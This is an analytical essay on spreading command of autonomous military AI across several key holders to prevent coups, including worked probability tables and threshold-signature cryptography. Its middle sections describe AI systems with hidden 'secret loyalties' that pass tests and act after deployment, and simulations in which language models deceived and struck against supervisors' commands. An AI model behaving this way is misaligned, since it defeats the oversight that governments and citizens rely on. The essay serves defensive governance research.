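# Distributed control of military AI systems as a safeguard against concentration of power

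## Why leaders depend on soldiers, and what autonomous weapons change

Under distributed control of military AI systems, no single person can command a decisive share of a country's automated forces, either because several people hold separate parts of the command or because a major order needs more than one approval. Researchers who study the concentration of power propose it mainly as a safeguard against coups, in which a small group illegally seizes state power using force or the threat of force. A sitting head of government can also carry out a coup, called an executive coup or self-coup, by illegally removing the limits on the office.

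Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. An army that relied on them would need far fewer people than armies do now. Soldiers provide labour, but some of them may also refuse orders, and the case for distributed control begins with that possibility.

### How an order reaches the people who carry it out

In an army, squads make up platoons, platoons make up companies, and companies make up battalions. The chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates from the top of this structure to the bottom. A battlegroup combines different kinds of troops, such as tanks and infantry. It has around 600 to 1,200 members, with one human commander at its centre, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website.

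A commander can't direct a thousand people individually, so the commander sets an aim and subordinates break it down into smaller orders. Stefan Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses the example of an order to take and hold an island. By the time it reaches the lowest ranks, it has become many small orders, such as to steer a ship to a certain place, prepare the landing craft or fire at a particular target. Torges treats the army as a network and each person who receives, divides and passes on orders as a node. Commanders control a force only because the people below them pass on and carry out their orders.

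Armies demand obedience but leave a little room for judgement. A unit can question an order that does not fit what it sees on the ground, officers can carry out a reckless order so slowly that it loses its force, and soldiers can refuse an order that is "manifestly unlawful", a legal phrase that Torges cites. This room has to stay small, because an army cannot act as one body if all its members follow their own judgement. Still, it means that soldiers do not automatically carry out a corrupt order from the top. South Korean troops, for example, hesitated under martial law in December 2024.

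Soldiers have the same leeway over the information they send up the chain of command. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a warning system signaled an American missile attack. According to the Arms Control Center, Petrov knew the system was new and untested, so he discounted the alert and did not pass it on to his superiors.

Dependence on soldiers is an obstacle for a leader who wants to use force illegally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government, and a workforce to keep the economy going. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei similarly argues that today's autocrats need humans to carry out repression, and that there are things many humans will not do.

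Dependence on soldiers is a weaker check on leaders than it can seem. Soldiers have fired on crowds and joined coups many times, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters have never needed the whole army, only a minority willing to act while the rest stay passive. But they still have to persuade, deceive or frighten a number of people, any of whom may reveal the plot beforehand. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of people they need.

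### What changes when the subordinates are machines

Torges starts at the bottom of the chain of command and works up. At the lowest level, machines have already begun to replace people. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones, which take the place of human pilots who could question an order, hesitate or refuse. One level up, a lead machine such as a drone mothership can take an objective like suppressing the air defences in a sector and divide it into manoeuvres and attacks for a swarm. The person who used to direct the drones now directs only the lead machine.

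In principle, this process could extend beyond one or two levels. Machines could coordinate swarms, and other machines could coordinate those machines, until a single human commands a network that faithfully carries out any order from the top. Such a force would act very quickly and coherently. It would also have a single point of failure, because whoever captured the top position would control the entire force.

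The danger begins well before that extreme. Torges argues that it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, and by default that number falls with every human removed from the chain of command. In an invented example, a commander has ten unit leaders, each with ten squad leaders, who each have ten soldiers, for a total of 1,111 people. To turn half of this force against the government, the commander needs the cooperation of five unit leaders, their 50 squad leaders and 500 soldiers, or 555 people. If obedient drones replace the soldiers, the commander needs only 55 people. If machines also replace the squad leaders, the number falls to five, and if they replace the unit leaders too, it falls to zero, while the number of armed units at the bottom stays the same throughout.

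These figures somewhat overstate the check a human army provides, since soldiers may obey without knowing what they are part of. But they do show that automating the lowest rank removes most of the people who could object, and that automating the last few posts as well would leave no one.

Much depends on whether autonomous weapons are obedient. Developers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought expects some pressure to do so because military and government systems will attract close scrutiny. It does not assume that AI will be slavishly loyal by default, but it worries that some systems will be built with singular loyalty, meaning that they obey one person or small group above the law and every other authority. In one of its scenarios, this happens without anyone plotting it. Tensions with a rival power are rising, the military buys AI-controlled robots in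 a hurry, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. This seems more likely than an open demand for robots that ignore the law, and harder to detect from outside.

Torges names three actors who could exploit a chain with so few people in it:

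- An outside attacker, such as a hostile state, could hack a node that controls a large part of the force and turn that part against the rest.
- An insider could use control of the network to stage a coup. At the limit the only insider left is the person at the top.
- A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could make a catastrophic mistake or use its military position to disempower the human government.

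Forethought describes a danger, called secret loyalty, that combines features of all three. An AI system with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent commander. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass their security tests and carry out a coup after deployment.

A defence against one of these actors may not work against another. Authentication can prove that an order came from the president, which stops a hacker but not a president who gives an illegal order. Of the three safeguards that Torges borrows from nuclear command, only the check on the orders themselves addresses a corrupt leader.

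Some evidence about misaligned systems comes from simulations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, review experiments in which language models played national decision-makers. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models and found unprompted deception and even nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. These were text games played by models that are now well out of date, so the results can't be used to estimate how a weapon would behave in 2026. But they are a reason not to assume that a machine in the chain of command will at least obey.

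Power can become concentrated without anyone intending it. Torges expects this to happen as a by-product of armies seeking more capability at lower cost. Machines do not tire or freeze under fire, and once a rival has automated, an army can be forced to do the same.

### Amodei's warning about "fingers on the button"

Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and his essay defends supplying AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies. His main fear about autonomous weapons is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without any other human's cooperation. He has in mind an army far beyond any that exists today, with millions or billions of armed drones, directed by powerful AI, that could defeat any military and follow every citizen around.

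Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse such tools, and democracies that are competitive in AI second. Democracies have safeguards against using the army on their own people. In the United States, for example, the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of federal troops for domestic law enforcement. Because these tools need so few people to operate them, a government could use them to get around such rules and the norms that support them.

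Amodei treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as red lines, but he does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He thinks they have legitimate uses in defending democracies and call for "extreme care and scrutiny". He suggests oversight, perhaps involving branches of government other than the executive, but does not work out the hard part, which is who would hold a veto and over which orders.

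Amodei counts the people whose cooperation a leader needs, while Torges counts the points from which someone could control the force, some of which are computers. An army that needs many people's cooperation could still be vulnerable if one hacked server could send its drones orders that appear to have every required approval.

### How far automation has gone in 2026

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly machines can take over military work. In February, *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) described a front line that machines increasingly hold. Ukrainian ground robots completed over 30,000 missions in October, compared with 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). That total includes logistics and evacuation, so it measures how much the army relies on robots but is weak evidence about autonomous killing.

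The number of machines one person directs matters more to Torges's argument, but published counts are scarce. In January 2025, Sweden presented a drone swarm for use with ground troops. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters took off in formation and sent footage to operators on the ground. By June 2026, the defence company Thales had begun flight trials of a swarm under a single operator (Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*). The same month, the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics said that one operator had controlled several of its aircraft (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*).

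*Multi-drone control* (2026), published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine on November 6, describes one such system already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the drones fly there without GPS while software calculates routes for the whole group and prevents collisions. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The drones carry cargo, and one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry did not say how many drones are in a group.

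The American equivalent, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is still in development. It would let a single operator direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicles as one team. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) covers the Pentagon's November 19 announcement about the program, which began in January 2026 as a challenge to industry.

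Higher levels of command also use automation, mostly for advice. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. Fujimoto and Benz write that defence contractors have built command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically. A guest on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez expected swarms to bring dramatic change in command and control rather than in the aircraft, which fits Torges's concern with the middle of the chain. In October, Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had warned that AI might be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027.

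These systems are a long way from a fully automated army, and no country in 2026 has an army that one person could run without the cooperation of many others. If one operator could direct ten drones, the number that flew in the Swedish video, a force of a thousand would still need a hundred operators, plus people to load, repair and launch the drones. In the Ukrainian cargo system, a person still chooses the destination and controls the last minutes of the flight. Amodei noted in January that most weapons in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous.

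Military institutions are changing faster than the ratio of drones to operators. On September 30, 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the American military's 12th combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from several services. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* that the command will start in late 2027 and focus on advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work, according to a December 2 report (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Whether this concentrates control in fewer hands depends on how many of the machines the new headquarters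 directs itself rather than leaving to the existing commands.

### Distributed control is not the same as human control

Much of the public debate on autonomous weapons is about human control, the requirement that a person decide on the use of lethal force or at least be able to stop it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. It cites risks in battle: current models are fragile in unfamiliar conditions, adversaries can manipulate them, and operators trust them too readily. These are good reasons to have a person in the loop, but they don't depend on who that person is or require more than one.

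Distributed control is about how many people an order needs and who they are. If a president personally directed a million drones and approved every strike, human control would be complete, but distributed control would be absent. Control would be distributed if a swarm picked its own targets but nobody could activate it until a minister, a court and a parliamentary committee had each agreed. That arrangement would still break a rule that a human must decide on each attack.

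Having many people in the chain doesn't help much either if none of them is really checking. The Arms Control Center argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, says that as systems become more autonomous, human influence moves upstream into design, programming and authorisation, and authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators. This is no substitute for distributed control, because an engineer who shaped a drone's behaviour two years ago cannot block an order given tonight.

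To block an order, a person or body must have a recognised power to withhold approval. A key holder is a person or body whose approval counts towards the number an order needs. The approval threshold, written k-of-n, means that an order takes effect only when at least k of the n key holders approve it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it takes two refusals to block an order, and in general it takes n − k + 1.

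The arithmetic holds only if the key holders decide for themselves. If a president can dismiss two of the three and appoint friends in their place, the president in effect holds both of the keys that the order needs. The proposal therefore depends on independent authorities, meaning key holders whom the leader cannot appoint, dismiss or punish at will. A higher threshold makes abuse harder, but it also makes lawful orders easier to block. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a single holder who is dead, unreachable or bribed can stop the force from acting, and an enemy in wartime would have a strong reason to cause this.

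## The Forethought proposals for dividing command

The most developed plan for distributed control is only a few paragraphs long and appears in an appendix to Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They call their rules preliminary and admit "significant uncertainty" about which would work best. In an article Forethought published eighteen months later, Torges approaches the problem through nuclear command and pays more attention to whether a commander would accept such rules.

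### Four routes to a coup with military AI

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with autonomous weapons, and offers distributed control as the remedy for only one of them, a flawed command structure that gives too much weight to one person's orders. Here the weapons work as designed, and the person at the top uses them for a coup. Weapons loyal only to that person are the extreme case, but weapons that also follow the law could be vulnerable, because a leader with AI advisers could craft legal justifications that persuade the weapons to help.

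Secret loyalties would most likely give control to an executive at the company that built the AI. Tests at the time of purchase may come too late. If the company's internal systems already have a secret loyalty, they can pass it on to the military systems they help design and work hard to get those systems through the tests.

Hacking gives control to whoever has the best cyber capabilities. If one company's AI designed most of the weapons, they may share the same flaws, so an attacker could plausibly hack enough of them at once. The hacker could also be the head of state. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president uses secret cyber tools to disable part of an automated army and imposes martial law with the rest.

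Someone could secretly build up an armed force even if no automated army existed beforehand. With AI that can design weapons and run factories, a head of state could misuse military procurement to raise a personal guard, or a company could have its robots manufacture an armed force. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take the company scenario seriously. They expect the most advanced AI to run first inside the companies that develop it, where a few people could accumulate power undetected.

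Forethought proposes different remedies for the other three routes: several independent suppliers against secret loyalties, strong cyber defences against hacking, and government oversight of weapons development against a secret build-up. Approvers can't stop a drone that secretly obeys its manufacturer, or drones they don't know about. Dividing command may help somewhat against hacking if the parts of the command system don't share a flaw, because hackers would have to break into several parts instead of one.

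### Split command and joint approval

Forethought suggests two ways to distribute control, which can be called split command and joint approval.

Split command keeps the existing military hierarchy. Junior officers each take charge of a small group of weapons, and a general can command a large force only by going through them. This preserves the human posts that automation would otherwise remove. The officers can refuse, delay or warn someone outside, so they don't need a formal veto. The army has to keep paying and training them, and it gives up some of the speed and coordination that made automation attractive. Forethought doesn't say how small the groups should be, although much of the protection depends on their size.

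Under joint approval, a large force can act as one, but orders to it take effect only after several people approve them. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. An army would probably accept this more readily, because the delay comes before the operation and the machines can then act at full speed.

Forethought envisions high-ranking officials as the approvers, but it does not settle who would appoint them or who could dismiss them. If the head of state can do both, the officials are not independent, even though they hold keys. In this design only the court is clearly outside the chain of command. An order might have to wait for the court's approval, or it might take effect at once and the court could stop it later. Drones could occupy a parliament in an hour, so a court that acts afterwards would be too late.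 Waiting for a judge is tolerable before a domestic deployment, but there is no time for it when missiles are already in the air.

### Suppliers, off-switches and limits on domestic use

Forethought also proposes several measures for cases where the weapons can't be trusted. The military should buy from enough suppliers that no single one could enable a coup by subverting its products. Those suppliers must also use AI from different developers, because a shared developer could compromise all of their weapons at once.

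Autonomous weapons should also have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it works whatever the weapon's neural network has learned. But a plotter who holds the only off-switch could shut down the units that would defend the government, much as the president does in the hacking scenario, and a foreign enemy would try hard to find the switch. The off-switch therefore needs rules about who may use it, just as the weapons do.

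More speculatively, Forethought suggests a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could operate abroad, and at home only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. If citizens rebelled, only human soldiers could be used against them. This may be the most powerful of the supporting measures, because a leader who wanted to shoot protesters would still need people willing to do it. The ban requires a human army large enough to handle a rebellion, and weapons that can tell a citizen from an invader. A leader could try to get around it by claiming that protesters were foreign agents, or by using drones to block streets without firing. Forethought expects such dangerous edge cases and wants many independent groups to look for them before deployment. It would also apply similar rules to any general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a military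 force.

### Integrity, containment and soundness of command

Torges borrows three safeguards from nuclear states, which have long had to manage overwhelming force controlled by a few people.

Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on securing the systems that carry orders. Containment limits the damage when someone breaks in. No single point in the network should give access to too much of the force, and the whole force should not share one vulnerability. An attacker who captures a control station should get one squadron rather than the entire fleet. Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves, including genuine ones from the top. Either more than one party must agree to commit the force, or those lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

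Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and from malfunctioning or disloyal machines. But soundness restricts commanders themselves, and it usually cannot be introduced without their agreement. Torges therefore expects them to resist soundness, the only one of the three safeguards that would stop them from misusing the force.

Joint approval is a form of soundness. Split command combines soundness with containment, and a commander might welcome only the containment. A general has good reason to limit how many drones a captain can direct, but less reason to let the captain refuse the general's orders. An army could therefore have what looks like split command on its organisation chart, with many officers each directing a small group, while a general kept the technical means to bypass them all.

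### An order to occupy the capital

An invented example shows how the two designs differ. Suppose a country has 10,000 armed drones, and 3,000 are enough to hold the capital as long as the rest stay out. The commanding general wants to overthrow the government and needs a pretext. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) includes a scenario with a suitable one, in which a general claims that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government and orders an automated corps to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam congressional communications and disperse protesters.

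With no safeguards, the general gives one order and needs nobody's help. Under split command with 100 officers, each in charge of 100 drones, the general needs 30 of them. If each has a 5% chance of exposing the plot beforehand, independently of the others, the chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. The result depends heavily on the size of the groups:

| Officers in the force | Drones per officer | Officers the general needs | Chance that nobody exposes the plot |
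|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 300 | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 21% |
| 20 | 500 | 6 | 74% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 86% |

The 5% is an assumption, and a real general would do better than this by approaching friends first. The general could also hide the plan. One officer might receive an order to guard a bridge, another to close a road and another to jam a radio frequency against supposed saboteurs. Each order could look lawful on its own, so 30 officers could together carry out a coup without knowing about it. The other 70 officers would still have 7,000 drones between them, but they would have to discover what was happening and decide to fight before the general secured the city.

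Suppose the country uses joint approval instead. Seven senior officials, including the general, hold keys. Routine movements need two approvals, and a deployment in the capital needs five. For that deployment, the general has to persuade four colleagues, and three refusals block the order. These officials see the whole plan, so the general can't disguise it as a set of unrelated tasks. But the general has far fewer people to persuade, and once five have approved, no one else has to agree before the drones carry out the order.

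The general might also avoid the higher threshold by issuing a hundred routine orders, each moving 100 drones a little closer to the city. Each order would need only two approvals. To prevent this, the rule would have to depend on where all the drones would end up, not only on what each order does.

If the plotter is a president who appointed the other six officials, the court may be the only real obstacle. In a variant of Davidson's scenario, the general produces a legal memorandum in support of the deployment's lawfulness. It comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department whose opinions bind the executive branch, and the office's new head is an associate of the general. Approvers who relied on that advice could approve an illegal order in good faith, so they would need legal advice from a source the plotter doesn't control.

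A country could combine the two designs, so that the general needed both the approval of four other key holders and the cooperation of 30 officers. Forethought presents the designs as alternatives, but they seem to complement each other, because the key holders would see the whole plan and the officers could still refuse if the key holders wrongly approved it. The combination would be slower and more expensive than either design alone.

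### Why a leader would accept the rules, or keep them

All of this assumes the rules are still in force when the general gives the order. Davidson describes how someone could remove them without breaking any law. In his scenario, set well into the future, thousands of officers each command a slice of a fully automated American military. An AI system then receives an order to merge all the slices into one interface, from which one person could direct the whole force. The order is authentic and comes from people with full legal authority. Davidson poses this as a hard case and offers no solution. The example suggests that changing the command structure should require at least as many approvals as the most dangerous order that can be given through it. Otherwise a leader who couldn't get approval for a coup could get approval for a reorganisation that lets them carry it out alone.

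A leader might also prevent anyone from adopting the rules. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson imagines how a president could get a robot army loyal only to the president, by firing senior officers who disagree and relying on a supportive Congress not to look too closely. Davidson believes this would violate the principles of the US constitution, but is not sure it would be illegal, because nobody has legislated for such an army.

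Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. One is that a leader can't remove all of them alone. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people might resist if a leader tried to abolish shared decision-making, because they would lose influence. This argument is convincing when the approvers have a power base of their own, as a court or a parliament does, but much less so when they are officers whom the president can quickly replace. A government that dislikes one supplier's terms may also be able to find another supplier.

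Forethought also argues that efficient safeguards are harder to justify removing, and gives the example of information security that barely slows researchers down. This argument doesn't fit joint approval well, because joint approval makes people wait for each other, and speed is one of the main reasons to automate an army. In a war, a leader would have a credible military reason to drop the requirement, whatever the real motive.

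A better argument for rules that a leader could remove is that many leaders are opportunists. Someone who would seize power if it took one order might not spend years dismantling the obstacles first. Dismissing the approvers, altering the weapons' software and defending both decisions in public would also give opponents time to notice. Forethought thinks that removing easy opportunities might prevent most coup attempts. That is a guess about human behaviour, and such rules would do little to stop a leader who has already decided to stay in power at any cost.

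Finally, Forethought appeals to the veil of ignorance, a device from political philosophy in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Since nobody knows who will be able to seize power, even powerful people have reason to support protections. Davidson argues similarly in the interview that if everyone understands the risk, "we can all kind of keep each other in check". The veil of ignorance argument is weaker for a sitting president, who already knows that they command the army. It is better suited to a president near the end of a term, or to a party that expects to lose the next election, since both have reason to fear what a successor could do.

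Leaders may also want joint approval for their own protection. If one person's credentials can activate the whole force, anyone who steals them can activate it too. Requiring a second approval makes stolen credentials less useful. But a leader who is worried only about theft can assign the second approval to a loyal aide and remain as free as before.

Commanders may consent to distributed control more readily if the government writes it into contracts before the weapons exist, because they would not have to give up a power they already hold. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview suggest building agreement within the military that weapons procurement should follow principles such as distributed control. Forethought also wants its safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and notes that laws are harder to establish than company policies but also harder to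 remove.

### Whether the approvers could seize power themselves

Dividing control among a committee creates another group who might abuse it. Forethought discusses this danger for a different kind of committee, one that would interpret ambiguous rules that AI systems follow. If powerful and widely deployed systems always deferred to its interpretation, the committee could stage a coup by interpreting the rules in its own favour. Courts interpret the law today without posing this threat because people would stop deferring to them if their rulings became absurd. For example, the army would probably not support a supreme court that suddenly claimed all legislative and executive power.

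Joint approval could remove that protection. Drones that obey any order with five valid approvals will obey five conspirators, however outrageous the order. The danger depends heavily on whether the approvers can also issue orders, which Forethought leaves unclear. It describes weapons that "take orders from a large group of people" but then describes a group that approves orders. If the approvers can issue orders, any five of the seven can take over the country. If they can only accept or reject the orders of a general who holds no key, the five also need the general to join them. Separating the power to propose orders from the power to approve them is a simple improvement that any serious version of the design should include.

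Approvers who can only say no still have leverage. In the example, three of them could refuse to let the drones defend the country until the government met their demands. Requiring seven approvals instead of five would make it harder for the approvers to seize power together, but would let any one of them make such demands alone. Choosing approvers from different institutions would probably reduce both dangers, since a judge, a minister and an opposition politician would find it harder to conspire than three generals from the same headquarters. It would also give military decisions to people who know less about war.

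Split command doesn't need a committee, but it leaves the country exposed to a traditional coup, in which a group of officers conspires against the government. For example, thirty officers who each command 100 drones could take the capital without the general.

Forethought suggests that AI systems could follow what the members of its committee of interpreters would say if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, though it concedes that this is less well defined than following what they actually say. If the same idea were applied to approvers, weapons would reject valid approvals that seemed corrupt. Whoever trained the weapons to recognise corruption might then have more influence over the force than any approver.

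## Weapons that check for several signatures

A rule requiring five approvals to deploy drones in the capital restrains a general only if the drones reject orders that lack those approvals. If headquarters staff count the approvals and then send the order, whoever controls the headquarters can skip the count. Each weapon should therefore check the approvals itself, and digital signatures are one way to do this.

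A digital signature relies on two mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to produce one. Each signature is valid for only one exact message, so nobody can move a judge's signature from an order to patrol the border onto an order to occupy parliament.

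In the simplest design, every drone stores the public keys of five key holders and acts only on an order with valid signatures from at least three of them. Each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time, or someone could record a genuine order and resend it a month later. An enemy who captures a drone finds only public keys, which don't help forge orders. By contrast, whoever learns the code for a permissive action link, the coded lock on an American nuclear weapon, can unlock that weapon for any purpose.

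The drawback of this design is that the army has to give every drone a new list of public keys whenever a key holder loses an election, retires or dies. Whoever distributes the list could add keys of their own. A single public key for the whole group avoids this, if several people each hold part of the matching private key.

### Splitting one key among several people

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. For every group of five, the cabinet needs a lock that none of the five can open. That requires 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir replaces the locks with points on a curve.

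Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A judge receives the point (1, 10), a minister (2, 13) and the speaker of parliament (3, 16). If the judge and the speaker compare points, they can calculate that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. The line therefore crosses the axis, one step back from the judge's point, at 10 − 3 = 7. The judge alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 10), and lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere.

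A threshold of three uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one, and a threshold of k uses a curve of degree k − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which guarantees that k − 1 people who pool their points learn nothing about the secret.

The dealer can also draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out fresh points, so the key holders can change while the drones keep the same public key. Old points don't combine with new ones, so a thief who steals points over the years still needs enough from a single curve to recover the secret.

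People can hold different numbers of points. In one of Shamir's examples, a company requires three points to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone. An army could truthfully say that its weapons require three points and still leave one person in sole control, so an inspector needs to know how many points each person holds.

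Shamir's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the whole key from three executives' cards, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. This would be a serious weakness for an army, because anyone who had tampered with the machine could keep a copy of the key and sign every later order alone.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures remove that weakness. They let several parties jointly carry out the work of a cryptographic algorithm without ever combining the private key in one place (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). Each key holder's device uses its share of the key to compute a piece of the signature, and only these pieces are combined.

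*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method in detail. A computer called the coordinator passes messages between the key holders' devices. In the first round, each device generates secret, single-use random numbers and sends the coordinator values derived from them. In the second, the coordinator sends the devices the order and everyone's values, and each device returns its piece of the signature. The coordinator then adds the pieces together into what looks like one person's signature, so a drone needs only one public key and ordinary checking software.

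However, the drone can't identify which key holders approved. A court that later wanted to know would have to rely on a separate record, whereas a drone that counted individual signatures could store the names itself.

FROST also leaves several problems to whoever builds the system around it. A key holder who refuses to take part, or sends a faulty piece, can stall a signing attempt. The coordinator can then start again with someone else, so under a 3-of-5 rule one refusal can delay an order but can't block it. The coordinator also chooses the message, and the key holders have to check that they are willing to sign it. If hackers controlled the judge's tablet, it could display an order to guard a bridge while signing an order to seize parliament. Each key holder therefore needs a trustworthy device from a source the plotter doesn't control.

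Connolly and colleagues describe, in an appendix, a version in which a trusted dealer creates the key and distributes the shares. The dealer therefore sees the whole key, and a defence ministry in that role could secretly keep a copy. The key holders can instead generate the key jointly, which seems essential for a military system.

The technology is still maturing. NIST, the US standards agency, is collecting proposals for threshold schemes and scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026. FROST signatures also belong to a family that a large quantum computer could break. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its standard signatures of this type by 2035, well within the service life of many weapons. An army that wanted a working system now could have its drones count separate signatures instead, though this would require more upkeep.

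### How the internet guards its root key

The internet already depends on a threshold of this kind. Its root zone is the top level of the system that turns names into addresses. A master key authenticates the other keys that sign the zone, which lets computers detect forgeries. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the master key under contract to ICANN, which coordinates internet names. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), using the key requires three of seven "crypto officers", none of whom may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or the company Verisign.

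The officers usually meet four times a year at key ceremonies, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a routine signing: three officers, an administrator, two internal witnesses, a system administrator and two people who each know the combination of a different safe. One safe contains the device that stores the key, and the other contains the officers' deposit boxes, which open only with both an officer's key and the administrator's key. The officers take smartcards from the boxes and use them to activate the device. Staff load the request, confirm that it is genuine, sign it and lock everything away.

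Every smartcard has the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so security depends on who physically has the cards. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the device can also destroy the key if it detects tampering. However, the whole key exists inside that device, and the officers control access to it rather than signing with shares of their own. IANA uses secret sharing only for the key that protects the backups, and five of the seven shares are needed to recover it.

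The officers come from outside the operator, but they have less power to block than the threshold suggests. The operator maintains the list of officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) also covers what happens if officers can't attend before the existing signatures expire. If there is no time to reschedule and physical keys are not available, staff film the event and drill open the deposit boxes. If neither secure site is accessible, they create a temporary key elsewhere and publish it.

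These rules are sensible for keeping the internet running, but they let whoever controls the building bypass the threshold. The protection depends partly on outsiders noticing. The APNIC author, who is one of the community's representatives, describes the role as being a witness whose presence helps maintain public trust. An army would need a stronger barrier, because footage of someone drilling open a box is little use after drones have occupied the parliament.

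### How many key holders, and who chooses them

Suppose each key holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. With one key holder, the chance of misuse is 10%. With two who must both agree, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, misuse requires at least three corrupt holders. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and adding the chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.86%.

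A threshold must also let lawful orders through. If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, a 2-of-2 rule works only 81% of the time, because one absence blocks the order. A 3-of-5 rule works 99.1% of the time, because it fails only when three or more holders are missing, and it is also slightly safer than 2-of-2.

If there is also a 5% chance that the leader replaces all the key holders with loyalists, the total risk of misuse for 3-of-5 is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. The table gives the same calculation for other rules, including the root zone's 3-of-7 and the 5-of-7 that the general faced in the capital.

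| Rule | Misuse, holders independent | Lawful order gets through | Misuse, with a 5% chance that the leader replaces everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 90% | 14.5% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 81% | 6.0% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 3-of-7 | 2.6% | 99.98% | 7.4% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 97.4% | 5.0% |

Requiring 5 of 7 signatures instead of 3 of 5 cuts the risk from independent corruption by a factor of almost 50, but the total risk falls only from 5.8% to 5.0%. Halving the chance of replacement to 2.5% would lower the total for 3-of-5 to 3.3%. Once the threshold is reasonably high, protecting the key holders from the leader reduces the risk more than adding key holders does.

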